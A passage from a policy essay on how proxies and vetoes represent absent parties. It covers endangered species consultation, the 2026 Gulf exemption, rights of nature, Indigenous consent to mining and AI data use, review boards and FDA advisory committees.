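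Challengers gained more from NEPA than their Supreme Court record suggests, because they could lose a case and still delay a project for years. The regulator approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the challengers lost in May 2025. The Methow Valley ski resort was never built, though the lawsuit was only one of its problems. If judges defer to agencies sooner, opponents will lose much of their power to delay projects. In 2025 the White House council that oversees NEPA also withdrew its regulations, including those on limiting harm that the Court had cited in the Methow Valley case, and left agencies to write their own procedures.

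### A law that can forbid a project

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 can stop a project altogether. Section 7 forbids federal agencies from carrying out, funding or permitting anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy habitat designated as critical to it.

The rule was strong enough to stop a nearly finished dam to protect a fish about three inches long. In 1973 a biologist found the snail darter in the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, was building the Tellico Dam. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and a law student named Hiram Hill sued. By the time the Supreme Court decided *TVA v. Hill* in June 1978, the dam had cost more than $100 million. The Court halted the project by six votes to three, holding that Congress had not allowed judges to weigh the fish against the money.

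Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which could exempt a project from section 7. The committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", was made up mostly of senior federal officials. In January 1979 it unanimously refused to exempt Tellico because the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. The dam's supporters then slipped an exemption into a spending bill, which President Carter signed that September, and the Authority filled the reservoir in November. The fish survived in other rivers where biologists had moved some of them. Biologists later found more populations, and the government took the species off the list in 2022.

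The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes the current procedure, which has four main steps:

1. An agency whose project may harm a listed species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service.
2. After a formal consultation, the service issues an opinion on whether the project is likely to jeopardise the species.
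3. If it is, the service must identify any feasible alternative that would avoid jeopardy and still achieve the project's purpose.
4. The agency can adopt the alternative, drop the project or apply to the committee for an exemption.

An ordinary exemption takes at least five votes on a committee of seven or more. The committee must also find that no suitable alternative exists and that the project is in the public interest.

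The two services act as proxies for the species. They cannot stop a project themselves, but an agency that ignores a finding of jeopardy is likely to be sued and lose. The finding is therefore close to a veto, as long as someone with standing is willing to sue.

### No project stopped in 88,000 consultations

*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examines every consultation that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from 2008 to 2015. There were 81,461 informal consultations and 6,829 formal ones, according to *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman. The service found jeopardy in two of the formal consultations, or about one in 3,400. Neither finding stopped a project, according to Defenders of Wildlife, the conservation group that employed Malcom and Li.

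The veto may have no practical force. Li asked why the service had "virtually ceased" to find that projects threaten a species' survival, according to Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not* (2015). The service had made that finding much more often around 1990. Half of the informal consultations took 13 days or less, which is fast for a close examination, though many of the projects were probably minor.

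The other reading is that agencies change their projects beforehand, as we would expect when they bargain under a veto. The law also pushes the service towards changing projects. In testimony published by the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, Li explained that the service must suggest alternatives when it finds jeopardy. The number of stopped projects would therefore be low even if the service were strict.

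*Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019), a later study, supports the view that consultation achieves something. It examined 24,893 consultations with the marine service from 2000 to 2017. In 21 per cent of them, the service and the agency proposing the project disagreed about the project's effects on the species, usually because the agency had underestimated the harm. The service was therefore not just approving whatever agencies told it, although correcting an estimate does not necessarily save any animals.

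Neither data set records what agencies planned before they consulted. *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, a published reply to Malcom and Li, argued that their figures do not measure economic impacts. A project that a developer redesigns at great expense, or abandons at the planning stage, is not counted as stopped. The same gap also hides cases in which the service clears a project that then harms the species.

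Adaptation is probably the main reason the figure is zero, because the law steers nearly every dispute towards a redesign. It explains less well why findings of jeopardy became so rare. Agencies may have learned what the service would accept, but the service may also have avoided such findings because they bring political trouble.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

In May 2025 the marine service found that oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico were likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale, because ships could injure or kill the animals. Only about 50 are left, according to the complaint in Earthjustice's *Groups sue over exemption of all Gulf oil and gas activities*. The service proposed an alternative centred on technology to reduce collisions, and did not try to end drilling. Environmental groups sued because they thought the opinion too lenient, while Louisiana and the industry sued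 because they thought it too strict.

On 13 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that national security required an exemption. Under the Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption when the defense secretary makes that finding, but the Act does not define national security. The committee met on 31 March and voted unanimously for the exemption, its first since 1992 and the first ever on national security grounds. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to Wyner's (2026) campaign page, *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*. The committee concluded that the usual application and criteria did not apply, according to its order in the Federal Register, *Endangered Species Committee* (2026).

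Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Act* reports that Hegseth acknowledged the oil industry's operations faced no immediate halt under the wildlife law. He wanted to remove the risk that a court would strike down the service's opinion, which gave the industry legal cover for accidental harm to protected animals. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chaired the committee, objected to energy being "held hostage by ongoing litigation".

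Two of the six officials who signed the order supervise the agencies that act as proxies. Burgum's department includes both the Fish and Wildlife Service and the offices that lease the seabed for drilling, and Neil Jacobs runs the agency that includes the marine service. The ordinary override has demanding criteria, and in 1979 the committee applied them and refused to exempt a nearly finished dam. The national security route requires one official's finding, and most committee members said they had no discretion to refuse an exemption on that basis.

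The order keeps the protective measures already in the drilling programme but arguably drops the collision technology, which the service had added as a condition. The exemption also undercut the environmental groups' lawsuit against the 2025 opinion, and a federal judge ruled the case moot in June, according to Farah (2026) in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*. Other suits challenge the exemption itself, and House Democrats have introduced a bill to reverse it.

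The administration has been loosening the Act in other ways too. In October, Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) warned that hundreds of species could face greater threats from industry and development. In November, *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an explainer from the environmental group NRDC, listed polar bears, toads and bumblebees among the animals at risk from the latest changes.

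### Rivers, forests and lakes with rights

Some governments have since tried something closer to Stone's proposal. The phrase "rights of nature" covers very different powers.

| Place | Who may speak for it | What they can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Two official guardians | Speak and sue for the river, and hold part of its bed | In force since 2017, with existing permits left intact |
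| Los Cedros forest, Ecuador | Any person or community | Ask a court to enforce rights in the constitution | Court barred mining in 2021 |
| Lake Erie, United States | The city of Toledo or any resident | Sue governments or companies that violate the lake's rights | Federal court struck the law down in 2020 |

New Zealand's law settled long-standing Māori claims to the Whanganui River. The river's people and the government each choose one guardian for it. Officials who make certain planning decisions must recognise and provide for the river's legal status. This requirement is stronger than a duty to listen, but the guardians have no general veto. The law also preserved existing rights, so a hydroelectric scheme could keep diverting water from the headwaters.

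Ecuador's constitution has recognised rights of nature since 2008, though the country has no guardian's office. The local government of Cotacachi used these rights to challenge permits for mining exploration in Los Cedros, a cloud forest with many rare species. In November 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the permits violated the forest's rights, cancelled them and barred mining in the reserve. Such challenges do not always succeed, and an Ecuadorian court rejected a similar one against the Mirador copper mine in 2013. But at Los Cedros a plaintiff with standing could rely on a binding rule, and a court was willing to enforce it against the state mining company.

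Toledo's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2019, less than five years after toxic algae had left the city without safe tap water for about three days. It gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm business sued the next day, fearing liability for fertiliser running off its fields. A year later a federal judge struck the law down as too vague, because a farmer could not tell from it how much fertiliser was too much. The judge also held that a city could not regulate a lake shared by several states and Canada. The rights of nature in Ecuador's national constitution are also vaguely worded, but a business could not challenge them for exceeding a city's powers.

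### A lawyer for animals and a committee for animals

From 1992 to 2010 the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in criminal cases about cruelty and neglect. The lawyer could read the files, take part in the proceedings and lodge appeals. Without such a lawyer, the accused could appeal a harsh sentence, but nobody appealed a lenient one on the animal's behalf.

The last holder of the post, Antoine Goetschel, became well known for pursuing a case against an angler who had taken about ten minutes to land a pike. The angler was acquitted. In March 2010 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers nationwide, and Zurich abolished its own post at the end of the year. The canton's veterinary office took over the independent lawyer's right to act in these cases.

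The UK's Animal Sentience Committee, created by a 2022 law, reviews government policy rather than individual crimes. It can report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to a policy's harmful effects on animals as sentient beings. The law covers vertebrates, crabs and lobsters, and octopuses and their relatives. The environment secretary appoints the members and must give Parliament a response to each report within three months, not counting longer recesses.

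The committee can advise ministers, who must respond, but it can't take them to court or delay a policy. A minister can reply that officials considered the animals carefully and chose the harmful policy anyway, much as the Forest Service could have done with the deer. The committee's remit is still wider than the Zurich lawyer's in one important respect, because it can criticise a policy that permits a lawful but painful farming method affecting millions of animals. The lawyer could act only when somebody might have broken the law.

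### A guardian for future generations in court

*Juliana v. United States* tested whether legal standing could help people who do not exist yet. In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government for encouraging the use of fossil fuels despite knowing the danger to the climate. The climate scientist James Hansen joined the case as guardian for future generations. The plaintiffs asked the court to order the government to prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

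A district judge let the case proceed in 2016, but in January 2020 an appeals court ordered it dismissed, two to one. The majority accepted that climate change was injuring some of the young plaintiffs and that federal policy had contributed. It held that they still lacked standing because a court had no power to design and supervise a national energy policy. The majority considered the injuries of living plaintiffs and did not separately decide whether Hansen could represent the unborn.

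Young plaintiffs did better in Montana, whose constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". Sixteen of them challenged a law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld their victory in December 2024. They relied on an explicit constitutional right and asked the court to strike down a statute, which courts do routinely.

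The *Juliana* plaintiffs had also narrowed their complaint to seek mainly a declaration that the government was violating their rights, and the district judge allowed the change in 2023. The appeals court ordered the case dismissed again in May 2024. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear it, which ended the lawsuit after nearly ten years without a trial.

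## Indigenous peoples' rights to be consulted and to refuse

Many Indigenous peoples have a right to be consulted before a project starts on their land, and a few can refuse it, whereas the young plaintiffs in *Juliana* could sue only after the government had made its choices. Indigenous peoples hold these rights themselves, so no proxy has to guess what they want.

The usual standard is free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody has bribed, threatened or tricked the community into giving it. It is prior if the community gives it before the government approves the project, and informed if the community knows what the project would do, how long it would last and whether the damage would be reversible. The community decides as a group and by its own procedures, so a company cannot obtain consent by paying households individually.

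### Whether consent includes a right to refuse

| Source of the right | What the government must do | Can the community refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization Convention 169 (1989) | Consult with the aim of reaching agreement or consent | No |
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), articles 19 and 32 | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent to laws and projects that affect them | Disputed |
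| *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2007) | Consult on all projects, and obtain consent for large ones with a major impact | Yes, for the large ones |
| *Haida Nation v. British Columbia*, Supreme Court of Canada (2004) | Consult, and adjust the project where appropriate | No, while the land claim is unproven |

The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery in Suriname, whose government had let companies log and mine Saramaka territory without asking them. The Haida had claimed their islands off Canada's Pacific coast for more than a century but had not proved title in court when British Columbia transferred a logging licence there. The Canadian court held that the province owed them more consultation the stronger their claim and the more serious the possible harm, but it expressly denied them a veto. It also held that the company had no duty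 to consult them. Logging continued after the ruling, and British Columbia recognised Haida title twenty years later, in 2024.

People who read the UN Declaration as granting a veto argue that consent means little if the government can go ahead without it. Their opponents point out that articles 19 and 32 require governments to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent, whereas articles 10 and 29 forbid relocating them or storing hazardous waste on their land without it. The opponents infer that the drafters knew how to write a veto and did so only for the gravest harms.

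The leading view falls between the two. *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026), a report by the Australian Law Reform Commission, describes a "sliding scale" on which consultation is enough for minor projects, but projects that seriously threaten a people's rights need that people's consent. This fits the Declaration's text and the *Saramaka* ruling fairly well. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how serious the threat is. If the government deciding also wants the mine, it can avoid the veto by calling the impact moderate.

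### The veto in Australia's Northern Territory

Australia has tried a veto and a weaker right side by side. Under a 1976 federal law, Aboriginal people own about half of the Northern Territory. A company that wants to explore for minerals on this land applies to a land council, a public body that arranges meetings with the traditional owners, the people responsible for the land under Aboriginal tradition. The council must follow the owners' instructions to refuse or to negotiate terms. A refusal normally blocks further applications for five years.

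The Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production* quotes Edward Woodward, the judge whose inquiry led to the law, as saying that owners without the right to prevent mining would not have real land rights. But under the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987*, the federal government can override a refusal by proclaiming that the national interest requires exploration. It seems never to have done so, although Parliament exempted one large uranium deposit, Ranger, from the veto at the start.

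The owners also get only one chance to refuse. If they agree to exploration, they cannot later refuse a mine, as the Environmental Defenders Office, a legal charity, explains. They can still negotiate the mine's terms, but they have to decide whether to allow mining before anyone knows what is in the ground or what kind of mine it would need.

Owners do use the veto. In the five years to June 2024, they refused 14 exploration titles in central Australia and consented to 24, according to the Central Land Council's *Annual Report 2023–24*. Companies withdrew roughly 40 to 60 more (the council's tables give different figures for one year). At least four of the refusals concerned a single project, and 22 of the consents came in the final year, so the ratio could easily differ in another period. But refusals were common earlier too. Owners across the whole Territory refused 123 licences in the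 five years after 2007, while the government granted 133 on their land.

That is far more refusals than the agenda-setter model predicts, since in the model a company offers terms that the owners will accept. One likely reason is that companies apply through the land council and cannot first ask the owners what terms they would accept. Another is that some owners will not allow mining near a sacred place on any terms.

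Decisions are slow. In 2023–24 the Central Land Council took an average of 2.6 years to reach a consent or refusal, down from 5.4 years in 2021–22, a figure largely due to one drawn-out negotiation. The number of applications under negotiation rose from 204 in June 2020 to 306 in June 2024. The council partly blames companies that declined to attend meetings it had organised.

Around 2012, an exploration licence took about 54 months to obtain on Aboriginal land and nine months on other land in the Territory. Even a refusal took almost 32 months on average. One petroleum company faced an estimated A$260,000 in negotiation costs and did not go ahead. The veto process therefore also causes long delays, even for companies the owners would have welcomed.

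Mining has still continued. The Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements* notes that one of Australia's most productive gold mines was developed under this law, as were oil and gas fields. Owners who consent can negotiate payments, which in the early 2010s were typically 5 to 7 per cent of a company's on-the-ground exploration spending. When a mine opens, the federal government also pays an amount equal to the mine's royalties into a fund for Aboriginal people in the Territory.

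### The right to negotiate under native title

In 1992 Australia's High Court recognised native title, meaning rights to land that come from Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples' own laws and customs. The Native Title Act followed in 1993, and courts have recognised such rights over more than half the country. Native title holders cannot veto mining. They have a right to negotiate, but after six months the company can ask a tribunal to decide.

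The tribunal nearly always allows the project. The ALRC reports that it ruled on 200 contested proposals from 1994 to June 2024 and refused six. The law puts a heavy burden of proof on native title holders who want a refusal or conditions, and it forbids the tribunal from awarding them a share of the profits.

Many native title holders never get to negotiate. Governments can fast-track exploration licences, and the holders then have four months to object. If nobody objects, or the objection fails, exploration goes ahead without negotiation. The Central Land Council says the Northern Territory government requests this procedure for every exploration licence on native title land. Some owners can therefore stop a drilling programme, while others in the same region, represented by the same land council, can only object to it.

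| | Northern Territory land rights law | Native Title Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power over exploration | Refuse, or agree on terms | Often only to object within four months |
| Power over a mine | Negotiate terms once exploration has consent | Negotiate for at least six months, then a tribunal decides |
| Override | Federal proclamation of national interest | Tribunal ruling |
| Refusals | 14, against 24 consents, in central Australia in 2019–24 | 6 of 200 contested proposals, 1994–2024 |
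| Money | Negotiated payments, plus a fund based on royalties | Negotiated payments, but no award from the Act's compensation scheme |

The land council's refusal rate covers every application that owners decided, while the tribunal's covers only disputes that the parties failed to settle. But the tribunal's record also affects settlements, because a company that expects to win 97 per cent of contested cases has little reason to improve its offer. Native title holders who refuse that offer may end up with the mine and no share of the profits. The ALRC concludes that this puts them under significant pressure to accept whatever the company offers. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fall-back under native title is usually that the mine goes ahead, while under the land rights law it is that no exploration takes place.

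Compensation does little to make up for the missing veto. The Native Title Act has a scheme to compensate people for later projects that damage their rights. When the ALRC finished its report in March 2026, the scheme had produced no awards in 32 years, and a claim by the Yindjibarndi people was still waiting for judgment. This record weakens the case for Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, under which a developer may go ahead but has to pay.

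Negotiated agreements have brought many communities money and jobs. The political scientist Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh compared dozens of mining agreements and found that well-organised communities could get good terms even with weak legal rights. Less organised ones often signed poor deals, and some gave up the right to complain. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge that people had used for some 46,000 years. A parliamentary inquiry criticised clauses in such agreements that had kept the traditional owners from using legal remedies to prevent the destruction.

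The ALRC wants the law to ban clauses of that kind and to let the tribunal award a share of the profits. The ALRC (2026) also proposes that companies wait at least twelve months before going to the tribunal, while native title holders could go after three. It does not propose a general veto. These changes would probably improve the offers native title holders receive, because a company could no longer expect to save money by letting negotiations fail.

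### A refusal that held in India

The mining company Vedanta built an alumina refinery near the Niyamgiri hills in the Indian state of Odisha and planned to supply it with bauxite mined from the hilltops. The Dongria Kondh, who live on the slopes, regard the hills as the home of their god Niyam Raja. In April 2013 India's Supreme Court relied on a 2006 law about forest communities to rule that village assemblies should consider whether the mine would violate the residents' religious and other rights.

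The state government chose 12 villages out of roughly a hundred, and campaigners suspected it of picking those most likely to agree. All 12 voted against the mine that summer, with a judge observing. The environment ministry refused permission in January 2014. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined a state mining company's request to reopen the matter.

Formally, the villages gave their findings to the ministry, which made the decision. The refusal held partly because the ministry had already rejected the mine in 2010, and because a court had ordered the votes and judges had watched them. The unanimous votes also helped, since the state could not claim that a silent majority wanted the mine. The refinery stayed open with bauxite from elsewhere, so the company lost less than it would have if the hills had been its only source.

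### Consent that companies and officials arranged

The Philippines has one of the strongest consent laws on paper. Since 1997, a mine on ancestral land has needed the free, prior and informed consent of the people who live there, and a national commission has to certify that they gave it. The company pays for the consultation. The commission is supposed to protect Indigenous peoples, but it also runs the process that lets projects go ahead.

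In a 2012 study, Tessa Minter and colleagues examined how the consent process worked for the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the north-eastern Philippines. They found that officials carried it out poorly, the Agta had little ability to enforce their rights, and outside groups gave them too little support. Such cases show that a community can lose a legal veto in practice even when nobody overrides it. A few case studies cannot show how common this is across the country, and researchers may be drawn to places where something has gone wrong.

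For example, the commission recognised a newly formed council of elders, and the council consented to a gold mine on Mount Canatuan, which is sacred to the Subanon people. The traditional leader of the people living there opposed the mine and said the council did not represent them. A customary Subanon court later agreed with him. In 2011, after years of mining, the company acknowledged its wrongdoing and took part in a cleansing ritual.

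### Disputes over who speaks for the community

The Philippine commission's choice of elders mattered almost as much as the consent itself. In other places, the community really is divided. In Queensland, the Wangan and Jagalingou people had turned down an agreement with Adani, a company that wanted to build a large coal mine. In 2015 the native title tribunal allowed the mining leases anyway. A year later, a meeting of the group voted 294 to one for an agreement. Opponents said that the company had paid for the meeting and that many of the voters did not belong to the group.

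Twelve people formally represented the group in its native title claim, and five of them refused to sign the agreement. In February 2017 the Federal Court ruled in another case, *McGlade*, that an agreement of this kind was invalid unless every representative had signed it. This created the hold-out problem again, since one person could block a deal that everyone else wanted. Within months, Parliament changed the law to require only a majority to sign. AMPLA's *Amendments to Native Title Act give industry stability*, an article for resources lawyers, explains that the ruling had also put other mining agreements in doubt. The opponents' court challenges failed, and in 2019 Queensland extinguished native title over part of the site.

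A majority rule is reasonable if everyone agrees on who may vote. If they don't, a company needs to win only one meeting, and it can pay for people to attend. The government or a court then has to decide which faction is the real community, and this gives outsiders much of the control that the right to consent was meant to take from them. A community can reduce this risk by settling its membership and voting rules before a developer arrives.

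### Consent to AI training

Mining companies need a licence for a particular piece of land, so the government can ask whether the owners have agreed, but AI developers generally need no licence to train a model on recordings of a language.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gathered recordings of the Māori language with the speakers' permission and used them to build its own speech recognition. It turned down an outside company's offer to buy such data. Its licence lets others use the material only in ways that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data included 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. Te Hiku's staff objected that a foreign company had taken the languages without asking the people they belong to.

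The licence protects only recordings that Te Hiku controls, not audio that a developer finds elsewhere on the web. A community that objects after training has no simple way to remove its recordings from the model. New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the country's founding treaty with Māori, found in 2021 that the government had not done enough to protect Māori interests in data when it negotiated a trade agreement. But the Tribunal's recommendations on such matters do not bind the government.

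It is also harder to say who could consent for a language than for a valley. Some speakers may want every company to support Māori, because children will use the languages that work on their devices. Others fear that outsiders will profit from the language and get it wrong. Te Hiku can speak for its own archive, and the people who recorded for it chose to do so, but no single body can speak for all Māori speakers, so a consent right would be easier to apply to an archive than to a whole language.

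### Data centres on and near Indigenous land

Indigenous communities have more control over the data centres that AI runs on. In the United States, tribal governments can regulate much of the land on their reservations. The Cherokee Nation has banned the largest kind of data centre on its lands and says it will not support projects without consultation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centers on its lands*. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), a survey on a blog about Indigenous law, found that some tribes were rejecting data centres, some were welcoming them, and others had paused them to study the effects and write policies.

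These differences are a good sign that the tribes are making real choices. Opinions also differ within tribes. *The Data Center Debate Taking Over Native American Tribes* (Ironcloud, 2026) reports that Native political candidates disagree about AI infrastructure. A proxy appointed to speak for "Indigenous interests" in general would have to pick a side in that debate.

A tribe's ban applies only to the land the tribe governs. In October 2026 the Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council in Montana voted to ban data centres. A Native activist was warning that one proposed near the Yellowstone River would cause "irreparable harm", while the neighbouring Apsáalooke, or Crow, had not taken a position, according to *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause "irreparable harm," Native activist says* (Ironcloud, 2026). The Northern Cheyenne ban cannot by itself stop a project elsewhere in the river's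 basin, even one that affects the same water.

Outside its own land, a tribe usually has to rely on consultation. Ironcloud (2026), in *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers*, accuses companies in New Mexico of treating consultation as optional. It may be legally optional for them, because the federal duty to consult tribes generally falls on government agencies. A company that builds on private land and needs no federal permit may have no legal duty to consult a tribe.

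Canada's *Haida* rule works similarly but also covers decisions by provinces. In January 2025 the chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation publicly objected to Wonder Valley, a huge data centre complex planned in northern Alberta on land covered by the nation's treaty. He said nobody had consulted his people, although the province's premier had already welcomed the project. The nation could ask a court to make the province consult properly, but it had no veto. Public pressure sometimes succeeds without a veto, as when a geoengineering test in Sweden was called off after the Saami Council objected.

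### What carries over to proxies

Consent rights rest on self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs. Traditional owners who refuse a mine do not have to show that refusing is good for them, but a proxy has to justify a refusal by the interests of the people they represent. If the invented county's advocate blocked the screening system because of a personal dislike of computers, the children would have a legitimate complaint. The Northern Territory's record of refusals is therefore no guide to how often a proxy should refuse, and it does not support giving a proxy a veto.

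The land councils are a more useful example because they act as intermediaries between the owners and the companies, much as a proxy would. Before a council signs an agreement, it must explain the project to the owners and follow their instructions. A proxy for parents or older children could follow the same rule, as a child's own lawyer does, but infants and the unborn cannot give instructions.

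The practical details carry over more easily than the justification. A company that pays for a consultation should not choose the participants. A refusal should last long enough that a developer cannot wear the other side down by asking repeatedly. A proxy should not have to use its only veto at the start. A county might ask its advocate to approve a six-month pilot of the screening system and then treat that approval as consent to permanent use, just as consent to exploration leads to a mine in the Northern Territory. The advocate would do better to approve only the pilot and decide about permanent use once the results are in.

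Early consent can also bind people who never gave it. In 1982, after years of pressure, Toby Gangale, the senior traditional owner of the Mirarr people, agreed to a uranium mine at Jabiluka in the Northern Territory. His daughter, Yvonne Margarula, led the campaign against it in the 1990s, but the Mirarr no longer had a legal right to refuse. They regained a veto only because the mining company, after large protests, promised in 2005 not to mine without their consent. It never mined the deposit, and in 2024 the government refused to renew the lease.

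## Ethics committees and expert panels in science and technology

The Mirarr regained their veto through a company's promise. In the United States, federal regulations protect people who take part in experiments by giving a committee a veto on their behalf. This committee, called an institutional review board, is usually based at a university or hospital and reviews research on human subjects before it begins.

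### A veto that works in one direction

The board can approve a study, refuse it or require changes. An institution's officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but may not approve one that it hasn't, as HHS, the US health department, explains in *Inadequate IRB Records*. The rule is section 46.112 of the department's regulations. If the invented county's advocate had the same power, the county could cancel the screening system after the advocate approved it, but could not switch it on after a refusal.

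The board must also have authority to suspend or end a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. It can therefore withdraw its approval in response to new facts, unlike traditional owners in the Northern Territory, who cannot refuse a mine once they have agreed to exploration.

Under this arrangement, officials can correct a board that is too lenient but not one that is too strict, so a researcher whose study is rejected can only revise it and try again. The veto covers only research that the government funds and, under eCFR's *Review by institution*, research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A company that experiments on its own users with its own money often falls outside both categories. Under the regulations, boards are also not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they protect the people in the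 experiment but not those whom the resulting technology might harm.

### A seat for prisoners

Adults can refuse to join a study, so the board mainly guards against risks they would overlook or feel unable to refuse. Prisoners may feel unable to refuse because other people control their daily lives. eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* requires a board reviewing research on prisoners to include at least one prisoner or "prisoner representative" with a suitable background. Most of the other members must have no connection with the prison apart from the board. If several boards review the same study, only one needs the prisoner or representative, according to HHS guidance.

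The rule brings in someone who may know what a prisoner risks by saying no, which is the kind of experience Byskov and Hyams want in a proxy. But the representative has only one vote, so the other members can outvote them. Prisoners also do not elect the representative.

The veto also depends on researchers asking for approval. HHS has sent letters to several universities, including Boston University Medical Center in 2013 and Bloomsburg University in 2020, after finding that research had gone ahead without a board's review or approval.

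### How much harm the boards prevent

The number of studies a board refuses is a poor measure of its effect. As with the wildlife consultations, a low number could mean that the board improves studies or that it approves them with little scrutiny. Counting required changes isn't much better, because rewording a consent form and halving a dose would each count as one change.

Measuring the harm that review boards prevent would require knowing what would have happened in the studies they altered, and nobody runs the original versions. Researchers could learn something when several hospitals' boards reviewed the same study and demanded different changes, but since 2020 federal rules have generally required a single board for such studies within the United States.

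Delay is easier to observe but just as hard to value. Some revisions prevent an injury, while others only postpone a treatment that later patients need. Those patients are absent parties too, and no board member has the job of speaking for them. The board will hear about an injury in a study it approved, but probably not about a patient who died waiting for the results of a study it delayed. This gives boards a reason to be too cautious, though it is unclear how much that affects their decisions.

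### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Drug advisory committees leave a much clearer record. Before the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it may convene outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The vote doesn't bind the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and followed the drugs until November 2022. The table covers votes on whether to approve a new drug.

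| Committee's vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA seemed to follow favourable and unfavourable advice equally. With more time, it approved nearly every drug the advisers had supported and a third of those they had opposed. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. So for many drugs, an unfavourable vote was followed by a delay of about two years rather than a final refusal.

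The delay may have been useful, since new trials could have resolved the advisers' doubts. But the FDA seldom asked the advisers whether the trials had done so. It held second votes on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had first opposed. The committee supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them. The advisers wanted to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

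Whether the FDA or its advisers look stricter can depend on how long a study follows each decision. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covered 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers 22 per cent of the time and was stricter than them in three-quarters of those cases. The study followed each decision for only a year, so it would have missed many later approvals.

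High agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't show that the advisers influence its decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, may predict what it was going to do anyway, or may serve on a committee that the FDA has organised to favour the result it wants. The agency also decides whether to hold a meeting, and it held 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

The FDA has since relied on its advisers even less. It went against them in three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With so few votes, the increase could be due to chance, since the earlier rate would produce three or more disagreements in seven votes about 9 per cent of the time. The fall in meetings is stronger evidence, because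 the FDA went nine months without one, until April 2026, as BioSpace reports.

In one recent case, advisers do appear to have influenced the decision. The FDA had twice declined to approve RP1, a treatment for advanced melanoma, and its staff still opposed it in July 2026. On 30 July the advisers voted 10–3 in favour, and about a week later the FDA approved it for use with another drug, according to AJMC (2026), a health-care trade publication. The advisers may have persuaded the agency, or they may have given its leaders grounds to overrule staff they already disagreed with.

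### Why an expert panel is only partly a proxy

Most members of these committees are specialists answering a scientific question, such as whether a trial shows that a drug works. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) describes a meeting, held the day before the RP1 vote, that focused largely on how a company had handled missing data in a trial of a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The experts voted 9–3 that the trial did not show the treatment was effective for the patients' heart disease. That vote may well serve future patients, but nobody had asked the experts to argue the patients' side.

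Some committees include members who represent patients, consumers or industry, and these members are closer to being proxies. But the selection rules are meant mainly to ensure impartiality. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, GAO, notes that members may not take part in meetings that could affect their financial interests. A proxy should meet that rule too, but unlike a neutral expert, it also has a duty to one party.

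Many patients can also speak for themselves. The RP1 vote followed what an analyst quoted by AJMC called "overwhelming testimony" from melanoma doctors, patients and their advocates. People who are ill now and want a drug have a strong reason to attend, but those who will fall ill in ten years don't yet know that they could lose money and time to a drug that doesn't work.

### The balloon flight in Sweden

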